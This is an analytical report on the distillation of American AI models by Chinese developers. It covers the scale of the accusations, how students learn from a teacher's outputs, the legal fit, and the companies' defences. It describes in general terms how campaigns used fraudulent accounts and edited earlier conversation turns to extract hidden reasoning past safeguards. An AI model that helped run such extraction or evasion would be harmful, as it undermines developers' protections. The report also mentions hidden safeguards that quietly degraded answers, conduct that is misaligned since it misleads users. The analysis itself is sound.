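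One way to test DeepSeek's account is to repeat the method on a model that has never seen a reasoning model's output. Success would show that copying was unnecessary, but would not rule it out. DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B comes close to such a test, since Alibaba released that model before o1. After RL, it solved 22.3 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, while Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version solved 7.9 per cent. It fell well short of R1, but it was a far smaller model. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, told *Nature* that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggest that the recipe works without OpenAI's examples, though he could not be completely sure DeepSeek had not used any.

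Comparing the models' style is less useful. Epoch AI mentions analyses that trace which models learned from which by the words and phrases they overuse, and some link DeepSeek's models to OpenAI's. But V3-Base could have picked up those words and phrases from the web pages that DeepSeek describes.

Records from both companies could settle the question. OpenAI could look for accounts connected to DeepSeek and collect the text its models sent them before January 2025. An independent examiner could then search for that text in the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train R1. DeepSeek has not published its training data, and the advisory's section on DeepSeek gives no sample outputs, volumes or dates of individual requests. Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that he had not seen anyone conclusively demonstrate that R1 drew on o1. The advisory does not conclusively demonstrate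 it either, and it does not list o1.

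## Training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones

The evidence that Chinese developers have since trained on the outputs of American models is much stronger than the evidence that DeepSeek copied o1. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, reports that three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI, Google and the American government made similar accusations during the year, and by the autumn Anthropic and OpenAI had made this kind of copying considerably harder.

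### How a rival uses the outputs

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Their student model learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer, which contain more information than the answer alone. API customers usually get only text, so a developer now asks the teacher for examples and trains the student on them as it would on any other text.

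*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how a teacher model's outputs can help at several stages of training. The teacher can write problems and solutions, or remove errors and duplicates from data the rival already has. If the rival can access the teacher's chains of thought, the student can imitate those too. The teacher can also grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning. A simple program was enough to grade R1's mathematics, but no such program can tell whether a model has rewritten a large piece of software in another programming language without breaking anything. A rival without a model that can grade such work well can pay for access to one.

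Securing the weights does not prevent this, because a developer at SL5 would still have to send customers the answers they pay for, just as one at SL1 does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that the company first saw in July 2026. The operators used ordinary requests to manipulate the models into reproducing reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. They did not break the company's encryption, compromise a database or get direct access to stored conversations.

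Limits on outgoing traffic slow the theft of a weight file, but they don't help stop rivals from training on a model's outputs. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, nearly the size of a weight file. But the text left in millions of separate answers, each of which looked much like those sent to other customers.

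### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic gave these figures for the three companies:

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

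Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers went through resellers, which spread the requests over many fraudulent accounts and replaced the ones Anthropic closed. Anthropic says it identified each developer from network addresses and other details in the requests, and in some cases from what other companies had seen. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

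Google and OpenAI made their own accusations the same month. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models but did not name a culprit, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

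Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covered activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. If all those accounts were active at once, they averaged up to about 850 exchanges each per day.

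Two days before Anthropic's report, the NSA, CISA and FBI had published the advisory that dealt with R1. The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's February report, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing. They said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's newest models, to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026.

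The companies making these accusations have an interest in being believed, because they compete with the companies they accuse, which often charge less or give their weights away. Anthropic also used its February report to argue for export controls on chips, which it had long supported. As evidence, it published one prompt, which approximated the ones it had seen, and no logs. The agencies have no product to sell, but their lists of models are not wholly convincing. Besides the problem with dates in the DeepSeek list, the Moonshot list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to use.

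Even so, the practice is almost certainly common, because some of the people doing it have written about it. Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents in November 2026, and AsiaOne carried it as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, having another OpenAI model translate them, and using the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese.

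These projects confirm that using American outputs was a normal way to work, but they were small and described openly, so they are not proof that anyone ran a secret campaign of millions of requests. Reuters also found that Chinese companies had built software to automate the process, and that the government encouraged distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. None of the government documents contained an instruction to distil American models in particular.

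### How much Chinese developers depend on it

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only factor, or even the primary one. Developers can use it only as part of a larger training process, mostly as a source of data, so it lets them speed up or skip some stages but not copy a whole model. She thought several other factors mattered at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese scientists, and that public information did not show how much distillation contributed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations also told Reuters that distillation was one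 factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner's view fits the evidence better. The number of requests shows how much effort a company put in, but is a poor guide to how much it gained. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges of the three companies in Anthropic's February report, yet makes some of China's most powerful models.

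The token estimates support his point. CNAS says that even a third of Lambert's total would be orders of magnitude larger than the data DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, which Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. But the three companies did not take equal shares, and DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it got between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than R1's fine-tuning data. On the same assumption, MiniMax got more than 120 billion. Both estimates include only what Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have collected more elsewhere.

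CNAS is more confident than Toner that distillation matters a lot. It argues that capable Chinese companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much into distillation if it didn't help. It adds that China has few firms that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may rely on American models instead. Both are reasonable grounds for thinking that distillation helps, but neither shows that it is "core".

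CNAS also explains why nobody outside the companies can settle the matter. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders don't have the starting model, the distilled data or the rest of the training data, and two full-sized runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't help much. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than on abstract puzzles, but that might be because programming and science are easier to distil, or because Chinese companies with limited compute concentrate on skills they can sell. Smaller experiments can measure how much a student model gains from a given set of outputs, as DeepSeek's did with outputs from R1.

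Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July 2026. They said they were open to acting on cases of intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments. Chinese scholars had defended distillation at more length in May, in Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The paper argues that distillation can bring a student model close to its teacher on particular tasks but cannot transfer an architecture or an efficient way of running a model, the areas where DeepSeek and Alibaba have made original contributions. This is correct, and DeepSeek's published methods are good evidence for it. But it doesn't settle how much of the finished models' skill, for example at programming, came from the outputs of American models.

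The Fudan scholars also accuse the Americans of double standards. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known early models on the outputs of OpenAI's models, and nobody called it theft. Elon Musk has since testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another. The scholars also cite Anysphere, an American company that built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and at first did not mention it. This example is weaker because Moonshot had released the model openly for others to build on, and Anysphere needed no false account to get it.

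### Why the law fits poorly

Sokhansanj reviews the main kinds of intellectual property and finds that none covers distillation well, though American officials and companies often call it theft.

Copyright protects the developer's software, which a distiller never sees. It does not normally protect a model's answers, because American law requires a human author. A patent protects a particular invention. Training on a model's answers does not by itself use a patented method, and American developers have not claimed that it does.

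Trade-secret law is a closer fit. It protects valuable information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. A model's ordinary answers don't qualify, since anyone with an account can get them. The best counter-argument is that a distiller with thousands of false accounts can learn far more than a normal customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, an American appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes that anyone could look up one at a time. But that case involved a private database and allegations of copied code.

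When Sokhansanj wrote this in July 2026, he said it would be different if distillers were getting full hidden chains of thought, but that there was no evidence of this. Some evidence has appeared since. OpenAI reported two months later that the campaign it had disrupted sought these hidden chains of thought, and Anthropic has since published figures on how much less of Claude's reasoning distillers can extract. A company that hides its model's reasoning and pays to defend it has a better claim to a trade secret than one that sells answers to the public. Toner suggests another possible claim where distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. It is unclear whether a court would accept either claim.

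Contracts are clearer. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. These terms give a company grounds to close an account or sue the customer, but they are much less useful against a developer in China that never signed up under its own name. They also don't bind others who later obtain the data. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has trained on American outputs, others can freely distil its model.

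Breaking the terms is not a crime in itself. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, covers people who enter a system, or part of one, without permission. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* that the law does not cover people who use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. Sokhansanj thinks it might still cover distillers who return under false names after a company has cut them off, but prosecutors would then have to deal with defendants who are in China.

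He opposes creating new property rights in outputs. AI companies trained their own models on other people's writing, and he argues that letting them forbid others to learn from the outputs would concentrate the industry further. The Fudan scholars mention a case that gives his argument some support. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

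### What developers have done

A developer could stop distillation by keeping its best models to itself, but it would then earn nothing from selling them. Otherwise, it has to tell distillers from paying customers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledges in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that every common method of distillation also has harmless uses. A request to analyse some data and explain the reasoning is normal, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts that behave alike are suspicious. Developers have trained classifiers, models that sort requests into types, to look for such patterns.

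Developers can only do this for traffic they see. Many customers use Claude or GPT models through a cloud company such as Amazon, which promises not to share their requests or the model's answers with its developer. CNAS notes that when a campaign is spread over several such services, each service sees only a fragment of it.

Closing accounts has become routine. OpenAI bans thousands of accounts in coordinated networks each week, and sometimes tens of thousands, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Distillers replace closed accounts within hours, so the number of bans is a poor measure of how much data still gets out. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had often posed as them. These checks also deter some honest customers, as Toner warned, and they miss data that is resold later. Some of the developers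 in Anthropic's September report had bought transcripts of other users' conversations from resellers, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The newest defences protect the chain of thought. To test their potential, Anthropic trained one student model on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of it. The first solved 80.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified and the second 71.8 per cent, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. In a similar comparison by OpenAI on cybersecurity tasks, the students that saw exact reasoning also did better. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but a student can still learn a good deal from what remains visible.

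Anthropic already hid much of Claude's reasoning, but distillers could sometimes extract it by editing earlier parts of a conversation and asking again. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit conversation history on some of Anthropic's newest models. A two-stage classifier also blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since late September. OpenAI has made comparable changes.

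Anthropic and OpenAI both report large improvements in their defenses against distillation. Early evidence suggested that distillers were getting 90 to 99 per cent less data, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026). In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports these test results from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November.

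OpenAI's figures come from attacks it ran itself, and real attackers may find methods it did not try. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if distillers learned to avoid detection, extraction would appear to have fallen. A rival that uses Claude to write exercises or grade answers may not need Claude's hidden reasoning.

### What the defences cost

Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who had been paying for trillions of tokens. It admits that doing nothing is easier for a company, because defences are expensive and distillers are customers. If other developers do nothing, distillers can move to them.

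These defenses also burden honest customers. According to Anthropic, the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, but that could still mean hundreds in every million, and customers pay for them. Anthropic has also warned that developers may need to rework software that changes earlier parts of a conversation, for instance to shorten a long one. O'Shei's complaint is more serious. People who leave an AI agent to work unsupervised often first learn from its reasoning that something is going wrong, and he argues that hiding this reasoning lets a bad process run longer before anyone notices.

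The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful for training. A customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it. People had reacted badly in June when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that made the model less useful for developing competing models. Anthropic estimated that these would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted. The safeguards were separate from Anthropic's defences against distillation, which users could see. Within days Anthropic made the safeguards visible and apologised for hiding them, in a statement that Willison reproduced.

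Sharing information costs less and would help counter campaigns that target several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing it through the Frontier Model Forum in 2026. But Toner had heard privately that their lawyers advised them to limit this, fearing that cooperation between competitors would break antitrust law. She asked the Justice Department to say clearly that they may work together on security. She also warned against measures aimed at distillation alone, which might take staff away from detecting cyberattacks or limit how American companies can sell their products.

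### What the government has done

In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused foreign organisations, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. He also called legitimate distillation a vital part of making smaller open models. The day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish the organisations responsible. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

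Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods to organisations on that list. Other bills would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. This would cost the Chinese companies some sales but would not stop them from collecting outputs. In November OpenAI called on Congress to legislate.

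Just Security argues for going further, starting with the Entity List, then restricting the companies' access to American cloud computing, and finally freezing them out of the American financial system if they do not stop. It concedes that China could retaliate by limiting exports of rare minerals. Adding the companies to the Entity List also may not achieve much. The government put Z.AI on the list in January 2025 over its links to the Chinese military, and the agencies' advisory accuses the company of distilling billions of tokens after that.

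The companies' technical defences may have had more effect. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The claim rests on a single anonymous source, but it is some of the best evidence that Z.AI relied on American outputs, since the safeguards would hardly have delayed a company that did not use those outputs.

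The delay looks modest. Z.AI had still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, and the source expected new American limits on chips in overseas data centres to push the release into 2027. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, an improved version of an existing model, which it says matches models about three or four times as large. This suggests Z.AI can make progress with much less access to American outputs, although the defences are only a few months old and the company can still use the outputs it collected before then.

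## How much capability DeepSeek-R1 passed to smaller models through its outputs

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models it had trained on R1's answers. One with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion, solved 72.6 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, solved 28.9 per cent. DeepSeek published the scores, the starting models and the size of the training set, so these models are a better guide to what a rival can gain from another model's outputs than the number of requests the rival makes.

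### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A language model computes a score for each token it might write next, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a student to match its teacher's probabilities. Their version of the formula includes an extra number, T, called the temperature:

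probability of a word = exp(its score ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ T) over all words

Here exp(x) means 2.718 raised to the power x. Suppose the text so far is "She drank a cup of" and only three words could follow:

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| coffee | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| gravel | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

A student that matches all three probabilities learns that coffee would also have made sense and gravel would not. At T = 1 the smaller probabilities are so close to zero that they hardly affect training, so Hinton and colleagues raised T. Each training step then changes the student's score for every word in proportion to the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities for that word.

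"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports an experiment on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities. In a second experiment, the smaller network's training examples included no 3s. After its bias against answering "3" was corrected, it still recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to "3" when it saw other digits.

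A customer using an API normally sees only the word "tea". A student that trains on this text treats tea as if it had a probability of 100 per cent. The teacher would have to finish the sentence about 20 times for coffee to appear once, and over 400 times for gravel. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here to predict the teacher's answers token by token. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a more elaborate method, describes fine-tuning on such text as the dominant approach.

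Long answers make up for part of this loss. A 5,000-token chain of thought gives the student 5,000 examples of what to write next, and shows it where the teacher checked its work or changed its approach.

### What DeepSeek's students learned

DeepSeek trained the smaller models by ordinary fine-tuning on R1's written answers, according to the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, although Epoch AI says they had access to R1's probabilities. The experiment is therefore fairly close to what a rival could do through an API, except that DeepSeek had R1's complete chains of thought, and American developers hide those of their own models.

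DeepSeek trained the student models on the same 804,745 examples it used for R1. The examples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion, which is less than the 6.4 billion that CNAS cites. Mathematics and programming account for 92 per cent of the tokens in the set. For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek had the teacher model write several answers and kept only the correct ones. Each student went through the whole set two or three times, with no reinforcement learning (RL) afterwards.

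The table shows the Qwen students, along with R1, GPT-4o and a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with RL and no teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
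| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| RL only, 32 billion | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but was 16 points behind it on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It scored 33.8 per cent on GPQA, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. A few billion tokens of worked solutions can teach a small model how to approach a mathematics problem, but they contain much less of the physics, chemistry and biology that GPQA requires, and a small model has less room to store such facts.

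The starting model matters too. The 1.5-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight students started as versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, which probably helped their AIME and MATH-500 scores. DeepSeek also trained two students from Meta's Llama family. The larger has 70 billion weights but solved slightly fewer AIME problems than the 32-billion-weight Qwen student.

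Comparing the students with the finished R1 slightly overstates how far they fell short of their teacher, because the reasoning answers they trained on came from an intermediate version. That version scored 74.0 per cent on AIME and 70.7 per cent on GPQA. The 32-billion-weight student scored 1.4 points lower on AIME and 8.6 points lower on GPQA.

The student model solved 25.6 percentage points more of the AIME problems than the RL-only model of the same size. DeepSeek trained the RL-only model for more than 10,000 steps, in which it generated over 5 million answers. The student instead trained on about 800,000 answers from a teacher, going through them two or three times. At the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token, three passes through the 4.3 billion tokens of data took the 32-billion-parameter student about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than a thousandth of the compute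 for pretraining V3-Base.

The comparison does not show that distillation can replace RL. Training the student models was cheap because DeepSeek had already paid to train R1, and DeepSeek expected that RL could substantially improve them. It concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more RL.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI used DeepSeek's results to estimate how much compute a model saves by training on a teacher's outputs. The students matched models that had taken several times as much compute to pretrain on GPQA, and a hundred or more times as much on MATH. Epoch AI was suspicious of such a large difference and looked for cases in which a student had kept most of its teacher's abilities across many subjects.

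Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. For models of equal size, training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so Olmo 3 needed about a sixth as much compute. Distillation was only one part of how the institute trained Olmo 3, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on how much distillation reduced the compute needed.

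OpenAI also distilled its "mini" models from larger ones, and the mini models' speed suggests that they have several times fewer weights. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference. But many everyday requests may be too easy to reveal a difference, and the mini models often do noticeably worse on tests of factual knowledge.

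Epoch AI weakly concludes from these cases that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities severalfold, though probably not tenfold. The estimate is rough because Olmo 3 used fewer training tokens and the mini models used fewer weights, and it is unclear how either would translate into savings for a rival working through an API. A rival has the advantage of paying only for a model's answers, while OpenAI had to pay for GPT-5 before it could make GPT-5 mini.

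Epoch AI also points out that abilities get harder to transfer as the student model gets smaller, and would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Developers may also tune distilled models to particular tests, which would make the models look more capable than they are.

MiniMax, at least, was unlikely to run short of data. Epoch AI estimates that it may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 23 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* compares such amounts with the 20 billion tokens in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning sets. Lambert thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable, and that this much data from Claude could meaningfully improve a model.

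But a token from Claude may improve a smaller model less than one from R1, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much reasoning helps, with a Llama model with 3 billion weights as the student and GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as teachers. The student scored 3 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on questions and answers alone, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on the teachers' reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, but less, as in Anthropic's own test.

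The gain was much smaller on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, where the student scored 11 per cent when trained on answers alone and between 12 and 16 per cent when the training included reasoning. Before this training it had scored below 1 per cent on GSM8K, so part of its large gain there may have come from learning how to set out a solution at all.

### Why distillation may matter less as RL grows

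Lambert thinks many people overestimate distillation because they overlook how much work comes after it. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he explains that developers mainly use a teacher's answers in an early round of fine-tuning, to get the student reasoning in roughly the right way. They then generate more data with their own model, filter it and run extensive RL.

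In developing R1, DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by RL alone, and it scored 77.9 per cent on AIME. The first model fine-tuned on R1-Zero's solutions scored only 59.0, and a round of RL raised its score to 74.0. V3-Base scored 78.1 after fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples and 79.8 after the last round of RL.

Developers have since added more RL. According to a summary on Interconnects, Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, with one stage of fine-tuning, then three stages of RL covering reasoning, acting as an agent and general use. In RL the model learns from its own attempts, and Lambert notes that generating those attempts uses most of the compute. A developer cannot replace them with text from Claude. The developer could have Claude grade them, but Lambert thinks using the strongest models this way would cost too much and help little.

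RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and training on a teacher's examples can get it there with little compute. A developer without a teacher can have its own model attempt each problem many times and train it on the rare correct answers. This takes more compute, but R1-Zero's success shows that a strong base model may not need such training before RL. Building thousands of varied tasks with automatic checks that the model cannot cheat is harder, and transcripts of another model's answers help only a little with that.

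Interconnected, a separate blog whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, also predicts that losing access to American models would set Chinese developers back only temporarily. Like CNAS, it says a lack of domestic data suppliers pushes these developers towards distillation, but it argues that a data industry would be much easier to build than one for advanced chipmaking equipment. It also argues that independent companies such as DeepSeek need distillation more than developers inside large technology groups, which have data from their other businesses. However, the largest distillation campaign Anthropic has reported was Alibaba's, so having other sources of data evidently does not rule out distillation.

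Lambert also doubts that the newest American models are always the most useful teachers. Switching to stronger teachers has been very difficult in work on Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open collection of reasoning examples, and a smaller model has often worked best. Some teachers even make a student worse. A strong model may skip steps that a weaker one needs, or use methods that the weaker one can imitate but cannot apply successfully to a new problem.

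*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that this effect varies by task. Stronger teachers gave no consistent advantage on a test of spotting formal fallacies, and on some tasks students did worse after training than before. In *The Distillation Game*, GPT-5.4 mini was the best teacher on GSM8K, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best on MATH. If a middling model can teach as well as the best, a rival cut off from Claude could learn from open-weight models, including other Chinese ones.

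### Evidence for a larger effect

The investment firm Sequoia Capital argues that distillation matters a great deal even if it explains only part of what Chinese developers have achieved. In its view, a teacher model greatly reduces the cost of closing the last and most expensive part of the gap between a strong base model and one near the frontier. DeepSeek's comparison of models with 32 billion weights partly supports this, since the distilled model performed much better than the one trained without a teacher.

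Newer techniques can produce larger gains. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used text from OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat to train Qwen3-4B, a student with 4 billion weights. The student's score rose from 24.2 to 65.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 7.1 to 41.7 per cent on the November 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. An older technique with the same teacher added only about 3 points on AIME, so the training method can matter more than access to the teacher's text.

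These gains were narrow, though. The student improved by less than two points on tests of graduate-level science, health questions and following instructions. The 24.2 per cent was Qwen3-4B's score with its "thinking" mode off. Alibaba had already trained the model to write long chains of thought in that mode, so the teacher may have brought out ability that the student already had.

A teacher can also take part in RL by commenting on the student's attempts. In *EvoOPD* (2026), the teacher reads an attempt and writes a diagnosis of what went wrong. The method uses the diagnosis to make a limited correction to the attempt's score, which is relative to the other attempts in its group, much as in GRPO. The teacher's text therefore improves RL while the student still learns from its own attempts.

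A large campaign might be able to get such help. Having a teacher comment on every answer R1-Zero wrote in training would take less than half the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax. But Lambert's objection about cost still applies if the teacher is an expensive model, and today's RL runs may be much larger than R1-Zero's.

Lambert expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a field where its model is weak. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A first set of good solutions from an American model could give a Chinese developer a starting point.

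Rankings of finished models add little to the evidence from these experiments. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, tracks the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the three American agencies, DeepSeek was already distilling American models while the gap grew. That counts somewhat against the view that distillation drives Chinese progress, but the gap might have grown more without distillation.

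DeepSeek's experiment and the newer ones fit Epoch AI's estimate reasonably well. Distillation can save a developer a great deal of work on a single skill, especially one with checkable answers, but much less across everything a frontier model can do.

### When a student can pass its teacher

Interconnected states that a student model can never become more capable than its teacher. This is usually true of a student that only imitates. Fine-tuning trains it to predict what the teacher would write, including mistakes, so perfect imitation would make it equal to the teacher, and in practice it falls short. During training it continues text the teacher wrote, but afterwards it has to continue its own, and an early mistake can lead to situations that its training examples didn't cover.

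The student can do better if the developer checks the teacher's answers and keeps only the correct ones, because it then trains on better work than the teacher usually produces. A teacher that solves a problem on one try in ten has a 99.9 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent tries (1 − 0.9⁶⁴). R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the AIME problems on an average attempt, but 90.0 per cent at least once in 64 attempts.

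The model that DeepSeek trained from V3-Base on the filtered set scored about four points higher on AIME than the version of R1 that had written the reasoning answers. It scored half a point higher on GPQA and half a point lower on MATH-500. The student had the same number of weights as its teacher.

A student model can also learn from several teachers. Hinton and colleagues trained ten speech-recognition models, whose averaged predictions were right 61.1 per cent of the time. A single student trained on those averages reached 60.8 per cent, probably better than any one of its teachers, while a model of the same size trained without a teacher reached 58.9. A rival could likewise take programming examples from one American model and mathematics from another.

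The student can also continue training with RL, where the teacher's ability no longer limits it. R1 overtook R1-Zero on AIME through RL after starting well below it, but it never caught up on GPQA, where it scored 71.5 per cent to R1-Zero's 75.8. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Anthropic's larger model, Claude Opus, and attributes much of this lead to skilful distillation from Opus inside the company.

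A rival outside the company has a harder task, because it learns from a model that the developer has already finished and chosen to sell. By the time the rival has collected the model's answers and trained on them, the developer may have a better model that it doesn't have to sell. To get ahead, the rival must also succeed at its own RL, which takes a lot of compute and people who know how to make it work.

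## Meta's hiring of researchers from rival labs in 2025

A rival that wants more than a model's answers can hire the people who built it. Meta made the largest recent attempt to catch up this way. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed even though Meta had years of experience with earlier versions and more chips than almost anyone. That summer its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and other competitors. About nine months later Meta had a model close to the frontier, though it scored well behind the leaders on harder tests in late 2026.

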